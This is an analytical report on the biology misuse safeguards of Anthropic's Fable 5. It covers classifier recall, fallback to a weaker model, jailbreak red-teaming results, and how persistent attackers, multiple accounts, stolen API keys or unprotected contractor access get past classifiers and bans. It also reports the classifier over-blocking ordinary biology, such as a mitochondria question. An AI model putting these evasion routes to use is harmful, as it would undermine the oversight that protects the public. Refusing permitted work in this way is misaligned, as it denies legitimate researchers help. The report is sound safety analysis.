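Once Fable's classifier catches most projects, improving it further reduces the risk very little. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the weaker model, Opus 5, and a better classifier doesn't change what that model can do.

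The share of projects held to the weaker model's help can differ a lot from the classifier's recall, which is the share of individual dangerous requests it catches. Suppose a project involves five crucial requests, and an answer from Fable to any one of them would give the team Fable's full advantage. If its misses were independent, a classifier with 95 per cent recall would catch all five only about 77 per cent of the time. It would need 99 per cent recall to hold 95 per cent of such projects. A beginner is easier to hold back because they need dozens of good answers.

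A catastrophe also requires that a successfully built weapon be used, deliberately or by accident. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the odds Anthropic gave for new weapons in its August 2026 Risk Report. The company put the chance that a given group makes an attempt, and the chance that an attempt succeeds, at 1 to 10 per cent each. It put the chance that a weapon from a successful attempt is then used at 5 to 20 per cent per decade.

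For a single group, these figures multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups. Even the low odds matter because the harm would be so large. Anthropic expects such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19.

The fallback arrangement directly changes only the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the first invented example, it cuts that chance, and therefore the whole product, by 57 per cent for a group that relies on Fable. The true effect could be larger, because Mowshowitz thinks groups would be much more likely to make an attempt if they expected to succeed, so making success less likely might also discourage some of them from trying.

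The size of the benefit also depends on what the release of Fable with safeguards is compared with. In its June system card, Anthropic judged that its safeguards "significantly reduce" the risk from new weapons, relative to releasing Fable without them. In the example, they reduce the team's chance from 5 per cent to 2.15 per cent. But if Anthropic had never released Fable, the team would have used an Opus model and had a 2 per cent chance. Compared with that, releasing Fable behind a good classifier adds a small risk, because the classifier misses some projects. This is consistent with Anthropic's rating of the risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

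### Fallback compared with refusal

If Anthropic switched off fallback and Fable refused every biology request that its classifier flagged, a malicious user could select Opus 5 in the same app and ask again. Opus 5 has no broad classifier, so the user would get the same help that fallback would have given.

Therefore, only the block removes the risk. Fallback adds no risk compared with a refusal, as long as anyone can use the weaker model directly. It saves legitimate users the time of choosing another model and repeating the question after a refusal. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic defended fallback mainly for this convenience, calling it "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

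People who act on impulse may be a small exception. Someone who would give up after a refusal automatically gets an answer from Opus 5 instead. This matters little for a catastrophic weapon, because a person deterred by one extra click is unlikely to finish a project that takes months.

Fallback and refusal would differ much more if Anthropic stopped offering Opus 5 directly and used it only to answer blocked requests. Suppose the team in the example has a 1 per cent chance of success without AI, and no other company offers a useful model. Refusing the blocked requests would then lower the team's average chance to 1.2 per cent, compared with 2.15 per cent under fallback.

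Anthropic refuses requests outright when even a weaker model's answer could do harm. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy. These requests don't fall back to another model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Anthropic's use of fallback in biology implies that it considers Opus 5's answers to most dual-use questions an acceptable risk.

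Fallback can still lower the risk indirectly. It lets Anthropic block more requests than users would otherwise tolerate, so the classifier limits a larger share of harmful projects to the weaker model.

The choice of fallback model matters less than it seems. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback, people with blocked requests began to get better answers. But Opus 5 was already generally available, so keeping Opus 4.8 would have added very little protection. If anything raised the risk, it was the release of Opus 5 with lighter biology safeguards than Fable's. The "weak model" in the formula is therefore the most helpful model that people can use without the broad classifier, whichever model answers the blocked requests.

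### Known weapons: the narrow classifier does most of the work

Moving from Fable to Opus 5 probably does little to reduce the CB-1 threat, which comes from people with basic training who want a known weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, as it does many earlier models, including Opus models. If both tiers can already give these people significant help, the difference between them is small, so under the formula fallback removes little risk.

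Anthropic's June system card lists fallback to a weaker model only among its measures against new weapons, not among its protections against CB-1. Those protections include real-time classifiers, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, quick responses to new jailbreaks and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic judged that they make catastrophic risk from known weapons low but not negligible.

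Unlike fallback, the narrow classifier runs on both tiers and blocks the help itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice has a 3 per cent chance of success with either Fable or Opus 5, and 1 per cent with neither. Moving the novice from Fable to Opus 5 would not reduce the risk. A narrow classifier that stops 95 per cent of these projects from getting useful help, on either model, would lower the average chance of success to 1.1 per cent.

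A failure of the narrow classifier is therefore serious even on a weaker model. The classifier was missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, which affected traffic from roughly 50,000 people, according to The Next Web. Nearly all of this period came before Anthropic had any Mythos-class model. But the company was already treating some of its models as potentially dangerous in novices' hands, so it could not rely on them being too weak to help.

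A well-resourced group trying to produce a known weapon doesn't fit either threat model well. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic assumes that AI makes little difference to whether such a group succeeds, because it could produce the weapon anyway. He mostly rejects this reasoning, since making a task much easier still matters. If he is right, neither safeguard protects well against such a group. The narrow classifier may miss its questions because they look professional, and Opus 5 may already have enough information about existing agents to speed up the work.

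### New weapons: the gap between tiers matters

The broad classifier is the main obstacle for an expert team developing a new weapon (the CB-2 threat), because the narrow one is meant to let most dual-use research through. The benefit of the fallback then depends on how much more Fable could have helped the team than Opus 5 could.

At the June launch, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. In blind comparisons in molecular biology, the company's scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses to those from Opus-class models about 80 per cent of the time. These results are evidence of a gap in June, but they don't show how large it is now, because Opus 5 came out in July.

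These hypotheses also complicate Anthropic's case that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2. The launch announcement described Mythos 5 as the company's first model to consistently produce novel and compelling scientific hypotheses, but the system card published the same day listed weak originality as one of the two main reasons for keeping it below the threshold. Both statements could be true, because an Anthropic scientist choosing the best of several ideas about proteins is doing a different task from a team planning a whole weapons programme. But if the announcement describes the model's originality more accurately, Fable could help an expert team more than the threshold decision suggests, and keeping that team on Opus 5 would reduce the risk more.

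A small advantage at each step can become large over a whole project. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, a team using a model that gives it a 74 per cent chance at each step would finish 4.9 per cent of the time. With a weaker model that gives it a 68 per cent chance at each step, the team would finish 2.1 per cent of the time. Two models with similar scores on short tests could therefore pose very different risks.

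Answering from a weaker model reduces the risk only if the stronger model has an advantage at each step. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's short biology tests, so any advantage Mythos 5 has would have to come from skills that those tests don't measure, such as noticing that an approach is failing. A team that can check its results and repeat failed steps would also lose less by using the weaker model.

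The team's skill could widen or narrow the gap between Fable and Opus 5. Anthropic reported that chemists who probed Mythos 5 found that users with more expertise and more practice in prompting it got more out of it. Experts might therefore benefit more than novices from Fable's extra ability. But they could also supply the strategic judgement that Opus 5 lacks, which would make it nearly as useful to them as Fable.

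The classifier may restrict a much smaller share of the most capable states' projects to Opus 5 than its accuracy suggests. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. In June, the company did not believe such states were prioritising these attempts.

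### What could shrink the benefit

The formula assumes that a blocked user has nothing better than Opus 5. If a rival's model will answer the team's questions and gives it a 4 per cent chance of success, the team can use that model instead. The team's average chance is then 4.05 per cent, even if Opus 5 alone would have given it only 2 per cent. If another company offers a model as helpful as Fable, Anthropic's block doesn't reduce the risk, but biologists still lose the use of Fable.

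The case for the fallback therefore depends on Anthropic's premise that Fable offers help available nowhere else. That premise can become false even if Fable doesn't change. Open-weight models may be only months behind Fable, and a rival's model may already be comparable, though that model weakens the premise only to the extent that its own safeguards let it answer.

Fable also continues to help with anything its classifier labels harmless. Any large research project includes some work that isn't sensitive in itself, and a team could use Fable for that part. A project that the classifier holds to Opus 5 would then still get some of Fable's advantage. If the harmless parts gave the team a third of that advantage, its chance on a held project would rise from 2 to 3 per cent, and the average across all projects would rise from 2.15 to 3.10 per cent.

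How much of Fable's advantage users can still get this way depends on what Fable is better at. The classifier withholds nearly all of the advantage if it is mainly in the restricted biology, but much of it may still be available if it is mainly in planning and keeping track of long projects in any field. Anthropic describes Fable's lead over Opus 5 in terms of long research tasks, so it seems likely that users can still get some of it. But a plan is of limited use if the model that made it can't discuss the science it depends on.

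Anthropic and Mowshowitz also disagree about how much a single answer could help. Anthropic considers sustained use more dangerous than one exchange, and argues that a model with poor strategic judgement is unlikely to provide much in a single interaction. Mowshowitz accepts that sustained use is worse but thinks one exchange could still help substantially. A group may be stuck on one problem because it lacks a specific fact or technique rather than strategy. If the classifier missed that group's request, a single answer could provide most of the help Fable has to offer.

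### How Anthropic can protect the benefit

Broad coverage partly addresses both problems. The more of the surrounding biology the classifier blocks, the less a team can get done with Fable and the less likely a crucial question is to get through. Anthropic describes Fable's blocks as "intentionally broad". This breadth causes false positives, though, and Anthropic's August update allowed more questions near the edge of dual-use research. Leakage will have grown unless the retrained classifier is precise enough that the additional questions it allows are no use to a weapons team.

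When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Reviewing a month of conversations may reveal a purpose that no single message shows.

The review can't cover work that the team does elsewhere, and it may be weaker on the fallback model. The rule covers Mythos-class models, but Anthropic lets some customers use Opus 5 under Zero Data Retention, which means it doesn't keep their conversations.

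Another reply is that the block delays access to dangerous help. Even if rivals or open models catch up within months, the delay is useful if governments and companies use it to improve DNA screening, outbreak detection and other defences that don't depend on any one model. Anthropic has said that new risks should not arrive before the scientific benefits that come with them, which is partly an argument about timing. But Anthropic can't guarantee the value of the delay alone, because it depends on what others do with the time.

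Anthropic has the most control over the gap between its own models. If it had released Opus 5.5 without the broad classifier, blocked Fable users could have switched to that model, and the benefit of the block would have shrunk to the gap between Fable and Opus 5.5. Anthropic instead gave Opus 5.5 a similar classifier and sent its blocked requests to Opus 5, which kept a larger gap between Fable and the model that answers blocked requests.

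In the invented example, suppose that newer versions of Fable raise a team's chance of success from 5 to 8 per cent. If the best unrestricted model still gives the team a 2 per cent chance, a block that holds 95 per cent of projects lowers the team's average chance to 2.3 per cent. If the unrestricted model has also improved and gives the team a 4 per cent chance, the average is 4.2 per cent. The block then removes 3.8 points of risk, more than the 2.85 it removed at the start, but the team is almost twice as likely to succeed as it was at the start. A company that reported only the risk its block removed could therefore appear to be making progress while the remaining risk was rising.

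### Is the gap overstated, and should the blocks be wider?

The best evidence that the gap is overstated comes from Anthropic's own short tests. Anthropic replies that the difference appears in longer work, which is plausible, but no trial has yet tested this directly.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because of the new retention rule. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, highlights how much Anthropic's CB-2 finding depends on evaluations that take a lot of human labour.

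Mowshowitz suspects the opposite error. He thinks Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 showed a good deal of uplift, which the company partly explained away by citing the model's weak originality and judgement. If Mythos 5 is more dangerous than Anthropic concluded, keeping people off it is more valuable. But the same evaluators might also have underestimated Opus 5, which answers the blocked requests and would then need stricter safeguards too.

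Anthropic could respond by putting the broad classifier on Opus 5 too and passing the requests it blocks to an older model. Several of Mowshowitz's arguments would support such wider blocks, particularly that one answer may be enough and that easier access to known weapons matters. He doesn't ask for them in his review, where he calls the existing classifiers "draconian" and accepts, at least for now, the company's rating of overall biological risk as low but not negligible. On Fable, by contrast, Anthropic wants to block fewer harmless requests.

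The value of wider blocks depends mainly on what other help a blocked user can get. Restricting Opus 5 would remove little risk if open-weight models can already give an expert team about the same help, and it would take a useful model away from many biologists. The case for restricting Fable is stronger because fewer alternatives are likely to match it. The broad classifier probably reduces the risk from expert teams working on new weapons, but nobody can say with confidence by how much, and the reduction will shrink as unrestricted models improve.

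## How well do the layers hold against determined misuse?

Skilled testers have bypassed early versions of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, though the few who did so thoroughly needed an average of about 50 hours each. There is much less public evidence about the broad biology classifier that Fable uses now. In the most serious lapses that Anthropic has disclosed, people reached models that were running without the classifiers, so they didn't need a jailbreak.

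### What testers found in 2025

Developers recruit outsiders to attack their safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its classifiers, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But the prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be used commercially.

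Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report gives the results of a later challenge, open to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers failed to stop 339 people on the first question, but only four of them got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that those four needed an average of 50 hours, and at least 33 hours each.

A grader scored participants' answers against a list of expected details, an advantage that a real attacker would lack. Participants relied heavily on this feedback, needing at least 40 rounds of it to pass the sixth question. Even those who had passed seven questions needed three or more hours for the last one, so their jailbreaks did not transfer effortlessly from one question to the next.

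The jailbroken answers also contained less detail. Across the eight questions they averaged about 4.8 points, compared with 7.0 for a version of the model without safeguards. Some of this gap comes from the rules of the challenge, since participants moved on as soon as they reached a passing score. On one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unprotected model's.

The challenge used classifiers that Anthropic never deployed. The company relied more on automated tests for the biology classifiers it was about to release. These classifiers blocked all the material from an internal trial on planning a biological attack, 72.3 per cent of the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6 per cent of WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Anthropic didn't expect them to block everything in the two public tests, because the tests' creators deliberately left out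 the most dangerous material.

Another test used about 10,000 examples, made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions. The classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent and let roughly 30 through. This is a good result against familiar attacks but weaker evidence about new ones, and 25 questions can cover only a small part of biology.

Before the release, human testers found several methods that could extract relevant information. In most cases the information was much poorer than an unprotected model would have given, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all the methods.

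The company also pays people who report universal jailbreaks. In May 2025 it offered between $1,500 and $26,000, depending on how good and general the jailbreak was, though the report doesn't give what it had actually paid. For 50 hours of work, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. This could attract a security researcher, but a CB-2 team with millions of dollars could offer far more for an unreported jailbreak. Anthropic hires outside firms to watch black markets for such sales, and said it would reconsider the rewards if jailbreaks were worth more than it was paying.

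Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can often respond quickly. A language model writes many variations on the reported attack, and the company retrains the classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 recorded attack prompts, training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. Retraining also made the classifier flag more harmless material, with false positives on one set of graduate-level biology questions rising from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

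Even with these repairs, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. The upper end of that range is 73 days a year. Such gaps would be of limited use to a novice who needs advice over several months. But Anthropic acknowledged that some people might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help, and for them a single day could be enough.

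### The 2026 figures are mostly about cybersecurity

The best-known robustness figure for Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, not biology. At the June 2026 launch, Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty testing the model's cybersecurity classifiers had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial round of testing, also on cybersecurity.

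The same is true of a test in which an external partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of the requests. The biology part of the announcement explains why Anthropic broadened its classifier but gives no testing hours, number of testers or bounty results.

Success in one field doesn't show that the safeguards work in the other, because the two sets of classifiers have to recognise different material and a weakness in one may not exist in the other. Even a strong result for biology in June would need to be repeated, because Anthropic retrained the broad classifier in August to allow more questions.

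More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July. Reading its discussion of the classifiers, Mowshowitz was most struck that UK AISI seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. He doubts that UK AISI is near the limit of what a capable attacker could find.

If he is right, a bounty programme that finds nothing is weak evidence of security, because the participants may not be skilled enough or try for long enough to find what a specialist team would. Anthropic aims to make its internal red team better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. That would be an improvement, but UK AISI's results suggest that outperforming the bounty participants is a low standard.

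Other companies have disclosed even less. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* says that OpenAI and especially Anthropic presented decent evidence that their safeguards against misuse were fairly robust, but it does not call this a full safety case. It says Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about safeguards. xAI said that its models answered only 1 per cent of harmful requests even when someone used a jailbreak, a claim the essay describes as dubious. Even if the figure were correct, it would not be very reassuring if an attacker could keep trying.

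### When two layers fail together

If two layers each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests and their failures are independent, only 1 per cent of those requests get past both. If the layers miss exactly the same requests, the second adds nothing and 10 per cent still get through.

An attacker's skill can cause both layers to fail together, even if they work in different ways. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten harmful requests are crude and one in ten is skilful. Each layer misses 2 per cent of the crude requests and 82 per cent of the skilful ones, or 10 per cent overall. If the layers fail independently within each group, about 6.8 per cent of all harmful requests get past both, compared with the 1 per cent expected from multiplying the overall miss rates. Among skilful requests, 67 per cent get past both. A low average miss rate can therefore hide poor protection against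 skilled attackers, who matter most.

Layers can also depend on the same software, so a single setting can disable more than one of them. The eleven-month lapse on contractors' conversations came from a setting meant only for internal use. According to The Next Web, this setting turned off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording flagged conversations or sending them for review.

The vetting of contractors was also weak. Outside vendors chose the contractors, and the Risk Report concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled people described by CB-1. Anthropic believes that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of these vendors.

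Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed in those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and most of the others came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

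That conclusion depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised harmful material. Only reviewing a random sample of the conversations it did not flag could show how much it missed. Anthropic concluded that similar failures it doesn't know about are more likely than it had thought. Its February 2026 Risk Report did not cover the contractors' platforms, and the company now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low rather than very low.

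### What happens when someone keeps trying

A classifier that stops 99 per cent of harmful requests can still fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The table gives results for other values.

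| Chance that one attempt gets through | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A classifier that is ten times better therefore forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts. It doesn't make success impossible.

Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that blocks one version of a question will probably block a slightly reworded one, so repetition helps less than the formula implies. But people learn from their failures, and someone who finds a universal jailbreak no longer has to rely on luck. People who need more answers also have to make more attempts. At a 1 per cent leak rate, a novice who needs 30 good answers would have to make about 3,000 attempts on average, while an expert who needs one would make about 100.

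Repeated attempts also give Anthropic more chances to detect the person making them. If monitoring catches 5 per cent of failed attempts, someone who fails 99 times has about a 0.6 per cent chance of going undetected. This is why Anthropic needs monitoring and account bans as well as classifiers. When it launched Fable 5, the company accepted that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could step in before anyone used them at scale.

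This strategy suits cybersecurity better than biology. A criminal who uses a jailbreak to attack thousands of computers needs to keep using it, which gives the company time to respond. But a weapons team may need only a few answers, and closing its account afterwards doesn't remove what the team has learned.

Counting blocks on Fable is also a poor way to identify an attacker, because honest biologists can often trigger the broad classifier. A block by the narrow classifier is a much better warning sign.

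Bans work best if the company can recognise the same person on a different account. Suppose it closes an account after ten failed attempts, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. An attacker with one account has a 9.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but an attacker with ten accounts has a 63 per cent chance. Where appropriate, Anthropic also shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies about the operations in its September 2026 threat report. The report can't cover people Anthropic didn't detect.

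#### Storing conversations and charging for blocks

When investigators learn of a new attack, they can search the 30-day record of traffic on Mythos-class models, for instance to find other people who used the same method. The company says it logs all human access to this data, doesn't train models on it and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

The time limit on stored conversations protects customers' privacy but makes slow projects harder to detect. If a project takes several months, the record will never contain all of it at once, so reviewers would have to notice part of the pattern before the relevant conversations were deleted.

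Charging for blocked biology requests, which Anthropic says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, is a weaker deterrent. Fable 5's launch price was $10 per million input tokens, so a blocked request of 1,000 tokens would cost about one cent, and 3,000 of them would cost about $30. Longer requests and very large automated attacks would cost more, but the well-funded team that the broad classifier is meant to stop could easily pay. The payment details may be more useful than the charges, since they can help investigators connect accounts.

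### Ways round the classifiers

Stealing a model's weights bypasses all the protections that run on the company's computers, including fallback to a weaker model. The stolen model would still have its trained refusals, but Anthropic's 2025 report considers the possibility that a thief could produce a version without safeguards and share it widely.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its security would make it very challenging for the vast majority of attackers to steal its models. But the company thinks the most capable states could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was still using its ASL-3 security measures in August 2026, and these do not cover attacks by nation states.

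The files at risk include those of an internal model, called Model 2, which the Risk Report describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic has no plans to release. Keeping the model private prevents ordinary customers from misusing it but doesn't stop anyone from stealing it. Anthropic plans ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, but it has tied this work to a threshold for AI that automates AI research, not to CB-2. Mowshowitz describes progress so far as marginal.

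People with legitimate access can also avoid the classifiers. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that this route stayed open for several weeks, and that for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological weapons help.

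Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of being tipped off, though that figure doesn't include the time the problem went unnoticed before the tip. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors probably did not use the model for biological weapons. Given this case and the eleven-month lapse, he thinks there is a good chance that anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers would have simply bypassed them.

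Trusted access for vetted researchers creates a similar problem because it deliberately removes the biology block. A dangerous person could get approval under false pretences or steal an honest researcher's API key. Anthropic's 2025 plan relied on manual vetting, security requirements for approved users, continued monitoring of their activity, and outside firms that look for leaked keys. The company considered abuse through this route unlikely, but at the time the exemption was from a classifier that blocked only weapons help. Access to a Mythos-class model without biology safeguards is much more useful to an attacker, and every laboratory that joins adds more people and computers that Anthropic has to trust.

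To reduce the danger from its own staff, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct. The contractor lapse shows that such a system has to cover every way into the model, because misuse on an overlooked platform would not appear in the logs.

### Outside checks on Anthropic's own assessment

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees aspects of Anthropic's governance, can ask for an external review of the August Risk Report but had not done so when the report came out. Mowshowitz thinks it should at least request one for the next report.

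Anthropic published a review by an instance of Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents, messages and code. The 24-minute review called the section it examined candid and largely faithful but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. An AI model can search a large record quickly, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the criticism. But Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, so its review can't replace one by people outside the company.

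SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report describes a stronger arrangement, in which an outside assessor sees all the unpublished data, asks follow-up questions and then publishes a conclusion. For the broad classifier, such an assessor could confirm how long testers spent on biology, how many succeeded and whether the fixes worked, without revealing how anyone got past it.

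## What do the safeguards cost biologists, and who gets fuller access?

Anthropic promoted Fable 5 in June 2026 as a tool for drug discovery, while blocking almost every biology question. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the company claimed a big lead over other platforms in drug discovery and scientific research. AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned that the model would send questions about biological and chemical research to an older Opus model.

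The blocks also affected questions outside research. When The Verge asked Fable about mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, the system sent the question to the weaker model. Mitochondria are a standard topic in school biology, so a classifier that blocks a question about them is mostly detecting the subject rather than judging the danger.

Anthropic wrote in August that it had known the launch settings would frustrate legitimate users, but had accepted this because misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic. The block also let the company release the model straight away to people in other fields.

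How much biologists lost depends on the alternative. If Anthropic had delayed the whole launch until it had a better classifier, biologists would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway, so they lost little from the early release. If the classifier Anthropic finished in August had been ready at launch, biologists would have had Fable's help with everyday biology questions about two months sooner, except while the model was suspended.

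### The critics' case

The most detailed criticism came during that suspension. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on the Cremieux blog, an anonymous biologist argued that Anthropic was making strong claims about biological danger without showing that it understood biology.

The biologist first argued that, because all technology is dual-use, anyone who wants special restrictions on one technology should have to show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which governments regulate. The biologist replied that people forget the regulations that didn't last, such as the US rules that once treated cryptography as a munition.

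This is a fair challenge to an argument from analogy, but Anthropic's case also rests on trials. AI models helped novices do far better on biology problems at a computer, but didn't clearly help them in a laboratory. Data on actual harm from a weapon that could cause a pandemic would come only after the catastrophe. That justifies some precaution, but not blocking school biology.

The second argument is that intelligence isn't what limits biology. There are roughly 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, and even a superhuman mind couldn't find the best one for a disease without slow experiments on real organisms. The post also uses an example from the company Mechanize. Nobody could have built an MRI scanner in 1925, however much they spent on medical research, because the scanner needed liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers. If technology advances gradually like this,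 governments can respond to dangers as they appear and don't need to restrict models in advance. Mechanize sponsored the post and builds training material for AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

If experiments are the bottleneck, they limit what both weapons teams and drug companies can do with a model, so the blocks would slow medicine less than the critics fear. The biologist also says that frontier models could save millions of lives, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this argument. But experiments may limit drug companies more than weapons teams, because a drug has to pass long safety and effectiveness trials that a weapon doesn't need.

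The third argument concerns Anthropic's tests. Outsiders can't see the questions in its biosecurity evaluations, so the biologist looked at BioMysteryBench, a set of data-analysis problems that Anthropic shares with people who apply for it. Within an hour, several problems looked wrong:

- One asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse.
- Another asked which sample a particular bacterium had contaminated. The sample in the answer key showed no trace of the bacterium and closely matched a fungus.
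- A third asked which patients had ulcerative colitis. The answer key listed samples 1 to 74 in order, while OpenAI's Codex gave a much smaller, scattered set in three separate attempts.

The biologist didn't check every problem thoroughly and admits some of these criticisms may be mistaken. Even if they are all correct, they don't show that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. A wrong answer key usually lowers a model's score, because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. But the errors are a reason to doubt Anthropic's quality control, and they make it harder to trust the other tests it keeps secret.

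The biologist's greatest fear was that the US government would believe Anthropic and require every developer to adopt blocks like those on Fable 5 at launch. People could then lose AI help with coursework and personal health questions. The biologist thought such a law would only delay access to frontier abilities by less than a year, because Chinese models are also available. Anthropic has since relaxed the launch settings, which makes this outcome less likely. But the post is right that an industry-wide rule would hurt biologists more than one company's fallback does, since they could no longer switch to a competitor.

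### Why most alarms are false

Because harmful requests are so rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. In an invented set of a million biology requests, 10 of them harmful, a classifier with 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate flags on average 9.5 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is:

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.095 per cent

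About one in a thousand flagged requests is harmful. Better recall would hardly change that share, because even perfect recall would catch, on average, only half a harmful request more. The share depends mainly on the false-positive rate, as the table shows for the same million requests and recall.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
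|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

The classifier would have to be a thousand times more precise for about half its alarms to be real. Having staff read every request flagged at the 1 per cent rate would be expensive, because 10,000 requests at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

The broad classifier blocks a whole area of research, and most of the people working in that area are honest. Suppose 50,000 of the million requests concern dual-use research, including the 10 harmful ones. If the classifier blocks 95 per cent of these and 1 per cent of everything else, it blocks 57,000 requests. Anthropic would count 47,500 of those blocks, or 83 per cent, as correct, even though at most 10 of the blocked requests came from somebody who meant harm.

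### How far the blocks have come down

Anthropic reports that the August update cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent, and that Fable 5.2 cut them by about 40 per cent compared with Fable 5.1. According to Help Net Security, the 40 per cent figure came from early testing across the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork.

These figures have different starting points, so they can't simply be combined. If Fable 5.1 blocked biology about as often as the updated Fable 5, every 100 biology blocks at launch would have fallen to 15 in August and 9 in November. But Anthropic may have measured the two reductions on different mixes of requests.

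The November figures also give a rough idea of what share of Fable's blocks concern biology. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent, and blocks overall by about 55 per cent. If biology and cybersecurity were the only two categories, biology accounted for about a quarter of blocks on Fable 5.1 and a third on Fable 5.2. These percentages are rounded, so the real shares could be noticeably different.

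None of this shows whether recall fell. If recall in the invented example dropped from 95 to 50 per cent, the classifier would flag 5 harmful requests instead of 9.5, but the total number of flags would stay at about 10,000. A company could therefore report the same 85 per cent cut in blocks whether recall was unchanged or had halved.

The public evidence on recall comes mostly from Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic gave no recall figure with the August update. In November it said that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as those of Fable 5.1, but Help Net Security's report of that claim includes no recall figure either. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 before its release, but testing the model doesn't show how many dangerous requests the classifier would catch.

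Blocks can also become less frequent because people change their behaviour. A biologist who knows that Fable won't answer virology questions may stop asking it and choose Opus 5 from the start. In live traffic, this would look like an improvement in the classifier even if the classifier hadn't changed.

### What professional biologists still lose

The August update mostly helped people with everyday and clinical questions. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research and drug development.

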